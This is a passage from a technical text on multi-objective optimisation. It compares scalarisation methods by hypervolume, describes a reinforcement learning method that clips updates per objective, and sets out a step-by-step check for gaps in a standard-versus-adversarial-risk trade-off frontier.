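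The study scores each method by hypervolume, the area of the region that its points match or beat, up to a fixed limit. In a trade-off between stiffness and maximum stress, Pascoletti–Serafini scored 0.1474, two versions of the constraint method scored 0.1463 and 0.1448, and weighted sums scored 0.1428 and left a large gap at a dent in the trade-off curve. In a trade-off between volume and stiffness, the order was the same, but the best score was only about 1% above the worst. Weighted sums scored highest when static stiffness competed with stiffness under vibration. All the methods used solvers that find local minima, so some of these differences may come from which minima the solvers found.

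Better optimisation can matter more than a different way of combining the objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues kept linear weights and changed how they trained agents that learn by trial and error. The methods they compared against typically combine the objectives before limiting how far one update can change the agent, so conflicting signals cancel. Their method limits the update for each objective separately, applies the weights afterwards, and rewards the agent for behaving differently under different weights.

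On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, the new method's hypervolume was 403,000, against 208,000 for the best competitor. In a shorter training run, going back to early weighting cut the hypervolume from 376,000 to 150,000. The paper cites a theorem that the achievable outcomes form a convex set in problems of this kind, where later rewards count for less and the agent's rule for choosing actions doesn't change over time. Weighted sums can then reach the whole frontier in principle, so earlier methods probably missed points because of failures in training. But the theorem covers all such rules, and a given network may be able to represent only some of them.

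### An order of checks for a gap

Suppose a sweep leaves a wide gap between two neighbouring models, with risks $(s_1,a_1)$ and $(s_2,a_2)$, where $s_1<s_2$ and $a_1>a_2$. If the loss, model and adversary meet the four conditions in the second section, and every mixture of permitted models is permitted, the frontier can't have a dent, so the gap must come from the spacing of the weights, a failed minimisation or a straight stretch of the frontier.

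Check the spacing first, because it takes only one more run. Minimise the weighted sum at

$$\lambda=\frac{a_1-a_2}{s_2-s_1},$$

the weight at which the two models tie. A model with a lower sum lies below the line between them, so the gap was at least partly due to spacing, and one can repeat the test on the smaller gaps on either side. In the linear regression example, whole-number weights up to 10 left a gap in adversarial risk between 3.44 and 4. The formula gives a weight of about 23, which returns a model at 3.71. In the threshold example it gives 1.27, where no threshold has a lower sum than the two ends.

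If the extra run finds nothing lower, the solver may have failed. One way to check is to start it again from each neighbour and from several random points, then compare the weighted sums of all the models found so far, as the previous section described. A weak attack on either neighbour can also create an apparent dent, so it helps to attack both again with the strongest available method.

Looking for a dent is worthwhile only then. The search can use the constraint method with limits between $a_2$ and $a_1$, or the Chebyshev method with weights aimed at the gap. If it finds a model below the line, the earlier minimisation failed, because that model has a lower weighted sum than either neighbour. If the solver keeps returning the two neighbours, the class may contain nothing useful between them, or the solver may be stuck.

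A model above the line may be unsupported if no known model beats it. In the threshold example, setting the limit to $c=0.843$ gives $b=1$, which is about 0.04 above the line. Someone who can choose between models at random should prefer a mixture of the two models at the ends of the line, and someone who needs a fixed rule can use $b=1$.
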